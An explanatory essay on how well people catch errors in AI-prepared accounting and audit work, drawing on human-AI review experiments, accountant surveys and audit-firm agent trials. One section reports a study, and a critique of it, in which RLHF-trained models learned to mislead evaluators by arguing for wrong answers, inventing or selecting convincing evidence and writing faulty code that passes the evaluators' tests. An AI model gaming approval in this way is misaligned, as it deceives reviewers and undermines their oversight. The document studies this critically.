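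The most accurate arrangement used the model's verdict where the model was confident and, elsewhere, a majority vote of people who had seen the quotations. It was right on 91.3% of all sentences, compared with 89.3% when the people had no help. The quotations may not explain all of this difference, because the group that saw them came later and many of its members had already practised on the task.

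### When help makes people miss more

A larger successor, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), had less encouraging results. It collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including factual questions and plans for AI agents that might be unsafe. Without help, the majority answer of three people was right 62.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet alone was right 65.3% of the time, but often on different items.

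The researchers tested two kinds of help. In one, people saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Gemini split the task into parts, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the few remaining parts to the person. On one set of questions, it filled in 96% of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

Neither method changed overall accuracy much, but both changed which items people got right. On items that Sonnet got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with the candidate answers. On items that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with the pre-filled parts, while accuracy rose on the items that the models got right. People who had help also recognised fewer of the unsafe plans and more of the safe ones, which for an auditor would mean missing more misstatements but wrongly flagging fewer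 sound accounts.

Sometimes the model's first choice was wrong but the list of candidate answers included the right one. In those cases, people who picked from the list chose the right answer only 11% and 16% of the time on two sets of items. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison of groups does not establish that the help caused the differences. The models in these groups also had no web search, while the models in the comparison had it for some of the questions.

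A firm that looked only at overall accuracy could easily miss this effect. If the model is right on a fraction *a* of items, then

overall accuracy = *a* × (accuracy where the model is right) + (1 − *a*) × (accuracy where the model is wrong)

With Sonnet, accuracy on correct work rose from about 76% to 83.5%, while accuracy on incorrect work fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. If the same rates applied to the hypothetical ledger, where the AI preparer gets 980 of 1,000 entries right, the reviewers' overall accuracy would rise from about 75% to 82%, and the new tool would look like a success. But they would catch only about four of the 20 errors, compared with about seven before. A change in the share of errors caught affects overall accuracy less when the preparer makes fewer errors.

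### Answers trained to win approval

The way developers train AI models may also make their output harder for people to judge. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the first model to score well on those predictions. If raters tend to approve answers that sound right, the model can improve its score by producing such answers, whether or not they are correct.

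Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how well people judged a model's answers from before and after RLHF. Thirty-five experienced readers judged answers about long passages, which they could consult, and had three minutes per answer. Ten students with programming experience judged programs, with up to ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. Participants earned more money for correct judgements.

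| Task and source of the training score | Judgements that were wrong, before and after training | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, score based on ratings for this task | 42.9%, then 58.5% | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
| Passages, score based on general user preferences | 40.8%, then 48.2% | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
| Programs, score based on two simple tests | 31.3%, then 45.7% | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

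The training barely improved the models' answers, but people approved more of them. In the first row, people ended up doing worse than chance. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so neither group was taking less care.

The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented or selected more convincing evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read but often passed every test the students wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3%, yet only the trained model's passed all of the evaluator's own tests. Similarly, an AI preparer trained to get its work through review could produce faulty financial statements that pass the reconciliation a reviewer relies on.

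In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that faults in the training produced much of this effect. The code cut the passages so short that, by their estimate, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer gave the model being trained enough information to answer the question. The scoring model never saw the passages, so its scores didn't depend on them.

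Chandna and colleagues reran the second row of the table with full passages, a newer model and a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model's score no longer rose while its accuracy fell. That behaviour did not return when they went back to the short passages but kept the newer model, so the shortened passages can't be the whole explanation. They did not repeat the tests with people or rerun the programming experiment, but they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect on programs.

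Wen and colleagues replied in a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They say they withheld the passages from the scoring model because people short of time can't check long documents either, and that many developers have to shorten long texts. They stand by their description of the effect as unintended.

The measurements of how often people were fooled still stand, but they are weak evidence of how often normal training produces such a model. The critique is also a useful warning for accounting. Suppose a company trains its AI preparer on which entries its reviewers accept, and those reviewers rarely open a contract. The company would be rewarding entries that look acceptable, and if the preparer also lacks some of the contracts, the training would have much the same faults that Chandna and colleagues found.

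### Evidence a person can check

The fact-checking and successor experiments suggest that what the AI shows people makes a large difference.

| Help people received | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results and quotations (Jain and colleagues) | 71.3% alone, 79.3% with help | 61.5% alone, 64.0% with help |
| The same, plus reasoning and a verdict (Jain and colleagues) | 71.3% alone, 86% with help | Significantly lower with help |
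| Candidate answers with short reasons (Shi and colleagues) | 7.3 points higher with help | 36.7% alone, 20.6% with help |
| Pre-filled parts of the task (Shi and colleagues) | 11.5 points higher with help | 36.2% alone, 21.8% with help |

Only the quotations helped people without making them worse at catching the AI's errors. People still had to decide what the evidence meant, and the quotations could be useful even when the model had drawn the wrong conclusion from them. In Jain and colleagues' tests, a verdict alone misled people less than a verdict with reasoning or a confidence score, so adding an explanation doesn't necessarily make a verdict safer. An explanation helps a reviewer who can check each step, but otherwise it mainly makes the verdict more convincing.

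An AI checker for the machine sale could therefore show the maintenance clause, the delivery date and the split of the price, each with a link to its document. The reviewer would work out the revenue and record it before seeing the checker's verdict. Shi and colleagues suggest testing a process in which people commit to a judgement before they see advice, but they did not test it.

Quotations can mislead too, because the AI chooses them. Some of Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted wrong answers supported by selective quotations, even though they had the passage in front of them. Software can confirm that a quoted clause appears in a contract, but the reviewer still has to read the text around it.

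### From paid raters to auditors

Auditors know far more about accounts than these participants knew about their tasks, which could make AI help less useful to them. Jain and colleagues' unaided participants improved with practice from 75.1% to 82.7%. After that, quotations no longer made a significant difference on the uncertain sentences, and the full output with a verdict and confidence score made people less accurate than they were alone. But CriticGPT helped experienced programmers, who had most of an hour for each program. An audit firm would have to test whether AI help improves its own staff's judgments, and repeat the test as they gained experience.

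Auditors also have more to lose than the participants, who risked at most a few dollars in bonuses. A partner who signs a bad opinion can face a fine or a lawsuit. Such stakes, which none of these experiments tested, might lead reviewers to open more contracts, or to keep the AI checker's clean report on file as a defence and look no further.

The experiments also used short material. OpenAI's programs each fit in one file, and each debate was about a single story. An auditor may need to connect a contract, a delivery note and an email, or notice that one of them is missing.

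Errors were also much more common in the experiments than they should be in financial statements. Half the single advisers in the debate study argued for a wrong answer, and Sonnet got about a third of Shi and colleagues' items wrong, so participants had good reason to stay alert. A reviewer who has just approved 200 correct workpapers has much less reason to expect a mistake in the next one.

Finally, the researchers knew which answers were wrong, so they could count how often people accepted them. An audit firm usually learns of a missed misstatement later, if at all, so it can't tell from ordinary work whether an AI checker is making its reviewers better or worse at catching errors. It could partly solve this by adding known errors to copies of old workpapers. Like OpenAI's contractors, it should include errors that the AI checker sometimes misses, because when the checker misses them,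 only the human reviewer can catch them.

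## Field data and surveys on accountants and auditors who supervise AI

Accounting software can record what a reviewer accepted and what they changed, although ordinary work rarely reveals which errors they missed. In *Human + AI in Accounting*, Choi and Xie (2025) used such records to study accountants who supervise an AI preparer. They worked with a company that sells AI-based accounting software and analysed more than 200,000 transaction records from 79 small and medium-sized businesses. They also surveyed 277 accountants and ran an experiment.

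The software classifies transactions, reconciles accounts and records accruals, which are entries that assign income or costs to the month they belong to when the cash moves in another month. Accountants can then change its work. The study covers bookkeeping with an AI preparer and a human reviewer, but no separate AI checker. Murray (2025), in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff*, notes that such tools were hardly used in auditing at the time.

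### Busier accountants and faster closes

Accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week than those who didn't and logged 21% more billable hours, according to a survey covered in the Journal of Accountancy's *Calculating AI's impact on CPAs*. The figures come from accountants' own descriptions of three consecutive working weeks.

The 55% refers to clients worked on in a typical week. CFO Brew's *Accountants are benefitting from AI* (2025) reports that AI users did not have a significantly different number of unique clients. An accountant with 20 clients, for example, might have worked on 14 of them in a week instead of nine. Some of the difference may also come from longer hours, since the increases in clients and billable hours together imply only about 28% more clients per billable hour.

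The blog post *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025) reports that heavy users of AI spent 8.5 percentage points less of their time on data entry, or about 3.5 hours in a 40-hour week, and more on client communication and quality assurance. This is encouraging because reviewers need time to check the software's work, but the total time spent on quality assurance doesn't show whether they were reading contracts or clicking through a list of approvals.

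AI users also closed the month's books 7.5 days sooner. The average close took 21.6 days, so they finished about two weeks after the month ended. An earlier close gives managers their figures earlier and lets an owner spot a cash shortage sooner, but it leaves less time for late documents to arrive. If a customer writes to the equipment maker on 18 January to say that a machine delivered in December failed its acceptance test, an accountant who closes on 22 January can still correct December's revenue. One who closed on 14 January has to reopen the month, or may not connect the letter with a sale in accounts that are already finished.

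### Who chose to use AI

These comparisons don't show that AI caused the differences, because the accounting firms had chosen to use it, as Choi and Xie acknowledge in the study's public trial registry entry. A well-run firm with tidy records might adopt new software early and would probably close its books quickly even without it.

Choi and Xie (2024) had hoped to avoid this problem. In *Generative AI in Financial Reporting*, they planned a randomised controlled trial, in which chance would decide who used the software. In an early summary of the project, they also proposed comparing companies that adopted the software at different times, such as one that started in January and one that started in March. This accounts for fixed differences between companies, but not for other changes a company makes when it adopts the software, such as hiring a better bookkeeper.

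The survey has its own selection problem, because nine of the 277 accountants worked for the firm that partnered with the researchers and nearly all the others used that firm's software. Such a group probably includes few accountants who had tried the product and given it up. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* reports that only about 10% of the sample used AI in their daily routines and another 10% had never tried it. Most of the sample fell between these groups, so the 55% depends heavily on how the researchers divided users from non-users.

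Working with a vendor was a reasonable way to get data that outsiders almost never see, and it doesn't make the results wrong. But the results describe only one product, used mostly by people who had decided to keep it. Someone should repeat the study with another vendor's customers before a firm plans its staffing around a 55% gain.

### More ledger accounts do not mean fewer mistakes

Choi and Xie report better financial reporting among AI users, based on the faster close and more detailed ledgers. AI users' ledgers were 12% more detailed, measured by the number of different accounts that a company's transactions went into. Murray gives the example of a business that replaces one broad payroll category with separate ones for bonuses, benefits and meals. A manager can learn more from the separate categories, and an auditor may find them easier to test.

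But we can't tell from this measure whether a transaction is in the right account. If the equipment maker's software puts £96,000 in an account for machine sales and £24,000 in one for maintenance revenue, the ledger is more detailed than one with a single revenue account, but it still contains the £23,000 misstatement. Inconsistency can also raise the count. If the software books the same taxi firm under travel one month and client entertainment the next, the company has used two accounts where a careful bookkeeper might have used one.

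The researchers originally planned to look at accuracy, accrual quality and whether the accounts helped predict future cash flow. Accrual quality usually means how closely estimated entries match the cash later received or paid. Such a test would be slower but would come closer to showing whether the books were right.

### What accountants do when the software is unsure

PYMNTS's *Does Gen AI in Accounting Live up to the Hype?* explains that the software in the study attaches a confidence score to each classification. Experienced accountants were more likely to step in when the score was low, while less experienced accountants more often accepted the software's answer even then.

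Besides trusting the software too much, less experienced accountants may also make too little use of its suggestions, according to a passage CFO Dive quotes from the paper. Because they don't know which answers deserve trust, they may show automation bias on one transaction and algorithm aversion on the next.

Experienced accountants used AI more than their juniors did to categorise transactions but less for accruals, which require more judgement. The differences are small. Each additional standard deviation of experience was associated with 6% more use for categorising transactions and 3% less for accruals.

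An invented example shows how reviewing by confidence score can reduce errors. Software classifies 1,000 transactions, 900 of them with high confidence. It misclassifies 1% of those 900 and 30% of the other 100. A senior accountant reviews all 100 low-confidence entries and corrects 24 of the 30 errors, while a junior accountant accepts every classification.

| | Entries | Errors at first | Errors left by the senior | Errors left by the junior |
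|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 900 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Low confidence | 100 | 30 | 6 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 39 | 15 | 39 |

The senior removes more than 60% of the errors by reading a tenth of the entries. Most of the remaining errors are in entries that the software was confident about and nobody read. To estimate how many there are, a firm would have to sample high-confidence entries too.

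The difference between seniors and juniors also has several possible explanations. MIT Sloan suggests that experienced accountants may be better at interpreting the scores. They may also have more authority to overrule the software, or handle clients whose unusual transactions need more correction. A change in the software's records shows that an accountant intervened, but not whether the accountant was right.

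### The experiment on following AI

Choi and Xie ran an experiment partly to deal with these problems. They planned to recruit about 300 accountants for tasks such as categorising transactions and reconciling accounts. They would assign AI help at random so that participants' enthusiasm for AI did not affect who received it.

In the pilot, accountants with AI help categorised transactions faster and more accurately than those without it. In the later results, AI help still improved accuracy on average, but relying on recommendations that went against the consensus could increase the risk of error. MIT Sloan reports that accountants tended to follow the AI even when it suggested diverging categories for an uncertain transaction.

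Accountants who supervise AI can do better overall and still be led into particular mistakes, as Shi and colleagues' participants were when judging other kinds of AI work. When the AI makes a divergent suggestion, a firm could send the transaction, with the receipt or contract attached, to someone who hasn't seen the AI's answer.

The experiment is stronger evidence than the survey about the effects of AI help, but the task it tested was choosing categories. It doesn't show that the same accountants would notice a missing contract or an accrual based on the wrong delivery date.

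### Whether auditors lose skills or never acquire them

If experienced people are the best supervisors of AI, firms need a way to keep developing them. MIT Sloan asks how organisations should prepare for accountants who have never worked without AI.

In *AI Use in Auditing*, Seethamraju and Hecimovic (2025) put similar questions to 14 people, mostly at the four largest audit firms. They started from the theory of technology dominance. According to this theory, people rely more on a decision tool when the task is complex and the tool is familiar and fits how they think, while experts rely on it less. The theory also holds that reliance eventually erodes skill. This deskilling can affect experienced auditors who stop practising and newcomers who never get the practice. Firms may find it harder to notice in newcomers, who have no earlier performance to compare with.

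A related danger is the illusion of competence, in which someone mistakes being able to operate a tool for being able to do the task. Seethamraju and Hecimovic cite earlier studies of ordinary audit software that found something like this. In one, novice auditors thought they were better auditors because the software made their tasks easy to complete. In another, novices completed tasks with a tool but admitted that they did not know what they were doing. In a third, novices who searched for weaknesses in a company's controls without a system found more than those who relied on one.

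The interviewees were fairly relaxed about all this. They said their firms limited AI to narrow tasks, let auditors choose whether to use it, and trained staff in new technology. At one firm, more than 10,000 people in 14 countries used a platform on which AI could do the first pass of a test and send the result to an auditor for review. A partner thought the skills needed for repetitive work might become obsolete without much harm, because young auditors were learning so many technical skills.

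The same partner also described a dilemma. Auditors need experience of manual work, so automating it has a drawback, but if firms give AI the work that requires judgement, "then auditors would lose experience". I find the second remark more convincing than the first.

 Learning to use new software doesn't teach anyone when maintenance counts as a separate promise.

The interviews are limited evidence about junior staff. Seven of the 14 interviewees were audit partners and the group averaged 12 years' experience, so most of them were describing a risk to other people. They had also learned the work by hand, which is why they could review what the tools produced. Seethamraju and Hecimovic observed no loss of competence, but they think it may appear as tools become more powerful and firms compete harder on cost. The tools their interviewees described were much narrower than agents that carry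 out a whole test.

Observing accountants at work avoids some of the problems of asking them about it. The University of Manchester's *Helping accountants use generative AI responsibly and effectively* describes a study at the accountancy firm Beever Struthers that combines observation, chat logs and interviews. Its early findings are that AI summaries can lose crucial context, and that accountants develop judgement through client contact, on-site work and mentoring. Junior accountants can more easily skip these activities when AI gives them a finished workpaper.

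### Can people learn to review work they never prepare?

No study has yet followed juniors long enough to show how automating their work affects the reviews they later do as managers. Carrasco's students gained only modestly from preparing workpapers once, and a junior may take five years or more to become a manager. A firm that automated its junior work this year might not see the effect on its reviews until the 2030s.

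Reviewing AI output could arguably teach people faster. In the invented ledger with independent errors, the checker's 67 flags include 18 real mistakes, while 67 entries chosen at random would include one or two. A junior who investigates every flag will therefore see far more errors than one who reads ordinary invoices. They will also reject 49 false alarms, which is good practice if they go back to the documents each time.

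But this junior never sees the shared errors, because the checker doesn't flag them. The junior also gets little sense of what normal contracts look like, which makes an unusual clause hard to recognise.

As a sensible compromise, juniors could prepare some sections from the source documents each year before seeing the AI version, then explain every difference to a senior. This would use time that the firm bought the software to save. It would also require enough juniors, and ITPro's *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme* reports that KPMG and PwC both made deep cuts to graduate recruitment last year.

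Tool design could reduce deskilling a little. Seethamraju and Hecimovic cite research suggesting that tools cause less deskilling when they offer explanations automatically and match them to the user's level of knowledge. For a new auditor, the tool might display a clause beside an explanation of why it delays revenue recognition, instead of a risk score. A firm could test in an afternoon whether the auditor can then spot a similar clause without help.

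### German auditors and the management report

Fabian and Ratzinger-Sakel studied a tool that works more like an AI checker. German companies publish a management report alongside their accounts, covering the business, its prospects and its risks. Auditors have traditionally compared this report with a long checklist of legal requirements. According to the University of Hamburg's *AI in auditing* (2026), the tool finds relevant passages, links them to the requirements and suggests points for the auditor to review. The tool also looks for calculation errors and marks changes between drafts.

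The tool's two-way links may be its most valuable feature. An auditor can check which requirement a passage in the report meets, or whether any passage meets a given requirement. Requirements with no passage attached are easy to see, so the tool can draw attention to an omission that a summary would hide. But the tool also hides the omission if it attaches an irrelevant passage to the requirement.

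In a survey, experienced auditors at one of the four largest audit firms in Germany generally thought the tool could make standard tasks quicker and better. They thought it less useful for questions such as how much discretion managers had used, what a subtle choice of words implied, or whether a statement about strategy was justified. Some worried about relying on it too much and losing skills.

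This division of labour is plausible, but the survey measured perceived quality. In Berger and colleagues' tests on a similar task, changing the prompt made a good checker miss most of the non-compliant passages. Auditors might like the checker equally well with either prompt if the screens looked the same and nobody told them what it had missed.

An auditor's position, experience and involvement in the firm's digital projects also influenced their opinion. People who help introduce a tool may understand it better than their colleagues, but they may also want it to succeed. If a firm asks only its project team whether the tool works, it will have trouble telling whether a favorable answer comes from knowledge of the tool or from wanting it to succeed.

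### What the surveys asked, and whom

Surveys of AI in auditing often question people who don't review AI work. The Irish Times reported in 2026 that 23% of audit committee chairs had "limited" confidence in AI. It cited the Centre for Public Interest Audit, which it describes as a policy and research group for large audit firms. Audit committee chairs appoint and oversee a company's auditors. They see the auditors' conclusions and can ask about methods, but rarely see workpapers.

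The 23% may represent only a few audit committee chairs. The Centre for Public Interest Audit's first survey, in 2024, questioned 100 investors, 101 finance directors of large listed companies and 35 audit committee chairs. If the 2026 survey included a similar number of chairs, 23% would be about eight people, and the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way.

Other answers in the same series look more favourable. The Centre for Public Interest Audit's *2026 Audit Trust Index* (2026) found that 79% of respondents were somewhat or very satisfied with how auditors were using technology and AI. Respondents had more confidence in AI than in auditors for processing large volumes of data, but more confidence in auditors for matters of judgement. Their greatest worry about AI was that auditors would rely on it too much and become less sceptical. Someone can be satisfied with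 the technology and still have this worry, so the 79% and the 23% don't contradict each other.

The survey also found that 96% of respondents were satisfied with the quality of audit processes, compared with 100% in 2025 and 81% in 2024. Audits are unlikely to have improved enough in one year to satisfy every respondent, so these figures are better read as a measure of reputation than of quality.

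Finance executives are closer to the work, because auditors send them questions and proposed corrections. Bloomberg Law's *Finance Executives Set High Bar as Outside Auditors Turn to AI* (2026) reports that half of those surveyed said AI had improved the quality of their latest audit. The survey covered audits of 2024 accounts, so its results reflect older tools. Executives can notice when an auditor asks sharper questions, but they can't easily know about a misstatement that both the company and the auditor missed.

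A Gartner survey from August, summarised by ITPro, found that 93% of audit leaders used AI in some way and 38% had a strategy for it. Only 30% used it for audit testing or writing scripts, while research, brainstorming and drafting were more common. Gartner's analyst was discussing "audit functions", which usually means companies' internal audit departments. The 93% figure is therefore weak evidence about the outside firms that sign audit opinions, and it provides little evidence about AI checkers even inside companies.

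EisnerAmper, an accounting and advisory firm, surveyed an even broader group, full-time American desk workers. EMARKETER reports that 77.1% of respondents said AI made them more productive and 1.9% said it made them less productive. Most desk workers are not accountants, so the percentages may be less relevant to auditors than EMARKETER's warning that people must now review and correct AI output while their deadlines stay the same.

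### Confidence is not a detection rate

None of these answers measures the share of AI errors that a firm's reviewers catch. If an AI preparer gets 98% of entries right, a reviewer who accepts every entry without reading it will also be right 98% of the time. That reviewer could honestly report high confidence in the results while catching none of the errors.

If 20 of 1,000 entries are wrong, a reviewer who catches ten of them and accepts everything else raises the detection rate from zero to 50%, but raises the share of accepted entries that are correct only from 98% to about 99%. Answers to a survey question about confidence in AI results would therefore barely differ between a useless review and a fairly good one.

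Experience doesn't reliably correct reviewers' impressions of their own skill. They know about the errors they catch, but work containing an error they missed usually looks like another success. A month in which no errors come to light can therefore raise their confidence without improving their skill. The illusion of competence would make this worse, because junior staff could feel more capable while becoming less able to do the work alone.

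In Choi and Xie's survey, 62% of accountants were concerned about AI errors, but their concern doesn't measure how well they catch them. Accountants who have no time to open a receipt will miss the same errors whether or not they are worried. Earlier research on workpaper review found that auditors of all ranks were overconfident about their own judgements.

The software in Choi and Xie's study could provide a better measure. It already records each classification, its confidence score and any change an accountant makes. With the client's agreement, a firm could seed a practice copy of the books with errors that have both low and high confidence scores, then count how many each accountant corrected. The firm could also count entries that someone accepted in one month and reversed in a later one. This second count takes little effort and uses real work, but it includes only errors that somebody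 eventually noticed.

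## AI-run audits and AI failures in professional firms

The software in Choi and Xie's study did part of a bookkeeper's job, but in 2026 KPMG's UK firm had AI agents carry out every phase of an audit. Meanwhile, its accountants audited the same company in the usual way. The Irish Times carried a Financial Times report on the experiment, which KPMG code-named Project Exponential. More than 100 agents reviewed the financial statements of an unnamed company in the FTSE 250, an index of mid-sized companies listed in London.

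A team spent four months building AI agents for an experimental audit. Staff set the agents' objectives and gave them information about the company's business and its previous audits. The agents gathered and analysed data, documented the analysis and drafted conclusions. Agents on different parts of the audit worked together autonomously and could suggest next steps. Staff checked the work periodically and challenged the conclusions before finalising an opinion. An audit partner then signed off the audit.

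KPMG did not rely on the experimental audit for the opinion it issued. The partner who signed the experimental audit therefore risked very little, and colleagues were auditing the same accounts, so we can't tell whether the partner would have signed if the agents' work had been the only audit. The press reports also don't mention whether the company used AI to prepare its accounts. The trial therefore involved an AI checker and human reviewers, but may not have involved AI-prepared accounts.

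A person had to intervene in one area because an agent failed to match a set of regulations to the company's documents. It would help to know how the failure was noticed. If the agent stopped and reported that it couldn't make the match, a control point worked as intended. If the agent reported a match and a reviewer found the mistake by opening the documents, human review caught a wrong conclusion. If the regular audit team's findings exposed the mistake, the agents and their reviewers might have missed it on their own.

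### Whether the agents asked better questions

Cath Burnet, KPMG's UK head of audit, said that in several cases the agents went much deeper than the regular team, and in some situations asked "better questions". This is believable because an agent can read every contract before it drafts a question, and a poor question takes up only a few minutes of the client's time. An ordinary team might ask the equipment maker for its December contracts, while an agent that had read all 4,000 might ask why eleven of them let the customer return the machine in January.

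But someone still has to get an answer, decide whether to believe it and compare it with other evidence. The Irish Times reports no case in which a better question led to a correction in the accounts. KPMG also judged the questions itself, and it hopes to sell AI-based audits. It could have shown both sets, unlabelled, to auditors from another firm.

The regular team may also have asked fewer questions because it had less time. Agents can pursue minor oddities in little time, whereas a senior with limited hours has to let some go. That would be a real advantage for the agents, but it would not show that they have better judgement.

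### What a complete log lets a partner verify

Burnet said the system provided "full visibility and full traceability", recording the agents' interactions with documents down to individual characters and timestamps. A partner who doubted the conclusion on the machine sale could open the contract at the passage the agent had used and see whether the agent read the delivery note before or after drafting the conclusion. A junior's workpaper is rarely this detailed, since juniors record which contracts they examined but not which clauses they skipped.

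A log of what an agent read doesn't show that the agent understood it. An agent could read the whole maintenance clause and still count the full £120,000 as revenue, and the log would be accurate. A log also can't show a side agreement that the company never supplied.

KPMG hasn't said how long the log was. If each of 100 agents recorded 2,000 steps, a reviewer spending ten seconds per step would need about 556 hours to read the whole log. A partner with 20 hours could read about 3.6% of it. Full traceability therefore lets a partner check any one conclusion closely, but doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked them all.

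Ordinary software can help the partner choose where to look. It could list files that no agent opened, documents that an agent first opened after drafting its conclusion, and every conclusion that changed when a member of staff challenged it. The last list would be especially useful, because a model may change its conclusion when challenged, whether or not the challenge is right. If the agents dropped sound conclusions as readily as unsound ones, the staff's challenges were a poor test. A partner who asked another AI system to summarise the log would again be relying on a summary.

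### What KPMG has not published

KPMG has released little information that would let an outsider judge the trial. ITPro asked the firm for more detail but had received no response when it published its article.

| Matter | What the press reports contain |
|---|---|
| Misstatements that each side found or missed | No figures |
| False alarms | No figures |
| Hours people spent on review | No figures, though KPMG sees "clear time-saving opportunities" |
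| Team size | Two partners, one director and an undisclosed number of senior managers and junior staff |
| Human interventions | One area described |
| Effect on fees | KPMG declined to say whether they would fall |
| Outside scrutiny | KPMG gave the FRC a high-level overview |

The first row is the biggest loss, because two audits of the same accounts offer a rare way to estimate how many misstatements neither side found. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping:

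estimated total = (number people found × number agents found) / number both found

If the regular team found 12 misstatements and the agents found 15, with nine in common, together they found 18. The estimated total is 12 × 15 / 9 = 20, so about two remain that neither found.

The estimate assumes that a misstatement found by one side is no more likely than any other to be found by the other side. In practice, some misstatements are harder to find than others, and both sides may miss a well-hidden side agreement, so the true number would probably be higher than two. The estimate also assumes that the sides work separately. KPMG's agents started with information from earlier audits by people, so their work may reflect some of those people's assumptions. Even so, a rough minimum would be more informative than a comment about better questions.

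KPMG plans to extend the project to up to 20 larger audits. Burnet said the technology was not yet available at the scale needed for thousands of audits, and that few companies had "clean" enough data. The first companies to take part will therefore tend to have tidy records, and probably fewer misstatements to miss. KPMG should be careful about applying their results to companies with disorganized records.

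KPMG also plans to have AI agents supervise other agents. Bloomberg Law's *KPMG to test advanced AI agents in next phase for audits* describes a pilot of "orchestration agents", which choose other agents for a task, launch the next steps and oversee the work. KPMG intends to use them in auditing revenue processes and the value of physical assets such as equipment and warehouses. If an orchestration agent never assigns an agent to read the maintenance contracts, the workpaper for that step will be missing, which is much harder for a reviewer to notice than a faulty one.

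### From parallel audits to live clients

PwC has run several "parallel audits" to test AI extensively without relying on it, according to its global assurance leader, Andy Hammond. The Irish Times reports no results from them. A parallel audit is a sensible way to begin, because investors still have the ordinary audit if the agents miss something.

PwC Australia (2025) announced that it was piloting an AI platform on five audit clients and intended to use it for all its audit clients by 2028. The platform's agents assess risk, design audit plans and test balances and controls, while auditors provide context, analysis and decisions (Accounting Times, *PwC Australia rolls out pilot program for AI-assisted full audits*, 2025).

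Letting an AI agent design the audit plan affects an audit more than letting it carry out one test. If the plan treats maintenance contracts as low risk, the agents that follow it will do little work on them, and a reviewer who reads the test results will find nothing to question. An hour spent challenging the plan in the autumn could easily be as useful as several hours spent reviewing finished workpapers in February.

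One PwC tool helps with walkthroughs, in which an auditor follows a transaction through a company's systems from the order to the ledger. According to Accounting Today's *PwC expects end to end AI audit automation within 2026*, the tool compares last year's walkthrough with this year's documents, highlights anything missing or changed, and drafts documentation for review. It should be good at finding a control that the company has quietly dropped, but less good at finding a weakness that last year's auditors missed, because the comparison would show no change.

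EY's agents already do some of the reviewer's work. Alkan (2026), a business journalist, reports that in April EY put agents into the platform its staff use on some 160,000 audits a year. The agents help assign tasks, answer questions with references to their sources, and raise review notes, which are the queries a reviewer writes on a workpaper. EY expected to add agents for gathering evidence and preparing workpapers later in 2026.

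With both in place, one agent could write a workpaper and another could raise the review notes. A manager who opened a workpaper with six answered notes might then assume that a senior colleague had reviewed it, as would have been the case in the past. EY could prevent this by labelling which notes came from a person, but the manager would still have to decide how much to rely on the AI-written ones.

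EY says its auditors decide whether the AI's output is accurate and relevant. Marc Welters, who chairs the Dutch association of IT auditors, told Alkan that as agents become more autonomous, the question is whether people control the whole process, not only whether each output is reliable. That seems right, because a manager could approve several good answers without learning that nobody had asked an important question.

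### A firm built around machine checking machine

KPMG, PwC and EY are adding AI agents to their existing audit methods, while Oath, a young American audit firm, is designing its method around AI from the start. "We want to do machine checking machine," says its chief assurance officer, former PCAOB board member Christina Ho, in The Daily Upside's *Christina Ho Has Questions About Your Audit Bill*, with a person remaining accountable for the result.

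Oath connects directly to its clients' accounting systems, bank accounts and document stores. It tests every transaction instead of a sample, and does so after each monthly or quarterly close instead of mostly at year-end.

The direct connection to the bank is probably the most valuable part of this. If an AI preparer has invented a payment to make an account reconcile, the bank's record will not contain it. Testing through the year also helps, because the errors in AccountingBench built up month by month. An auditor who finds an error in March can stop it from distorting the books for the rest of the year.

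Testing every transaction removes the risk that a sample will miss the bad ones, but it doesn't help if the checker's version of the rule is wrong.

Christina Ho says her biggest concerns about Oath's approach are automation bias and hallucinations, the false or invented statements that language models sometimes produce. She suggests that finance chiefs ask their auditors, "How do you know the AI output is correct?" The safeguards she describes at Oath mostly involve people. The software prompts employees to check particular items instead of accepting a finished output. Employees with about two years' experience can work directly with clients, but others review their work. Senior staff and the partner who signs the opinion must be certified public accountants.

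In Oath's job advertisements, the *AI Audit Lead* reviews the AI's output, identifies where it falls short and uses that knowledge to improve the system. The *Accounting Engineer* reviews outputs, validates documentation and shapes the prompts. A reviewer who can fix the prompt after finding a mistake could prevent the same mistake on every later audit, which few juniors at a traditional firm can do. But someone who wrote the prompt may be slow to see what is wrong with its results. Audit firms don't let people review their own workpapers for the same reason.

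These safeguards specify who reviews the output, but The Daily Upside gives no figure for how many errors they catch. The prompts to check particular items may also have the same weakness as review by confidence score. If the AI system selects the items with the lowest confidence, employees won't be prompted to check errors it made with high confidence.

Oath has a commercial interest in AI-run audits. Christina Ho says it charges 25% less than traditional firms and argues that other firms' fees should fall too. Accounting Today's *AICPA weighs PE and tech impact on audit independence rules* reports her comments on proposed AICPA rules about when licensing AI audit tools creates a conflict of interest. She told The Daily Upside that Oath could conceivably offer its platform to other accountants.

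A lower fee is harmless if the saving comes from no longer chasing clients for records, but it is a problem if people spend fewer hours reviewing. Finance chiefs who follow her advice to ask when their fee is coming down might also ask how many hours of human review it still pays for.

### Few firms measure whether AI improves the audit

In 2025 the FRC reviewed how Britain's six biggest accountancy firms used AI. Raconteur reports that all six had adopted it widely, but none had a formal process to monitor or quantify its effect on audit quality.

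EY told Alkan in 2026 that it tests and certifies its AI agents before release and then monitors them for drift, a gradual change in how a model behaves. But this monitoring only shows whether a tool still works as it did when the firm approved it. A tool that extracts 99% of contract clauses correctly could pass every month while the auditors who use it stop reading contracts and miss more misstatements than before.

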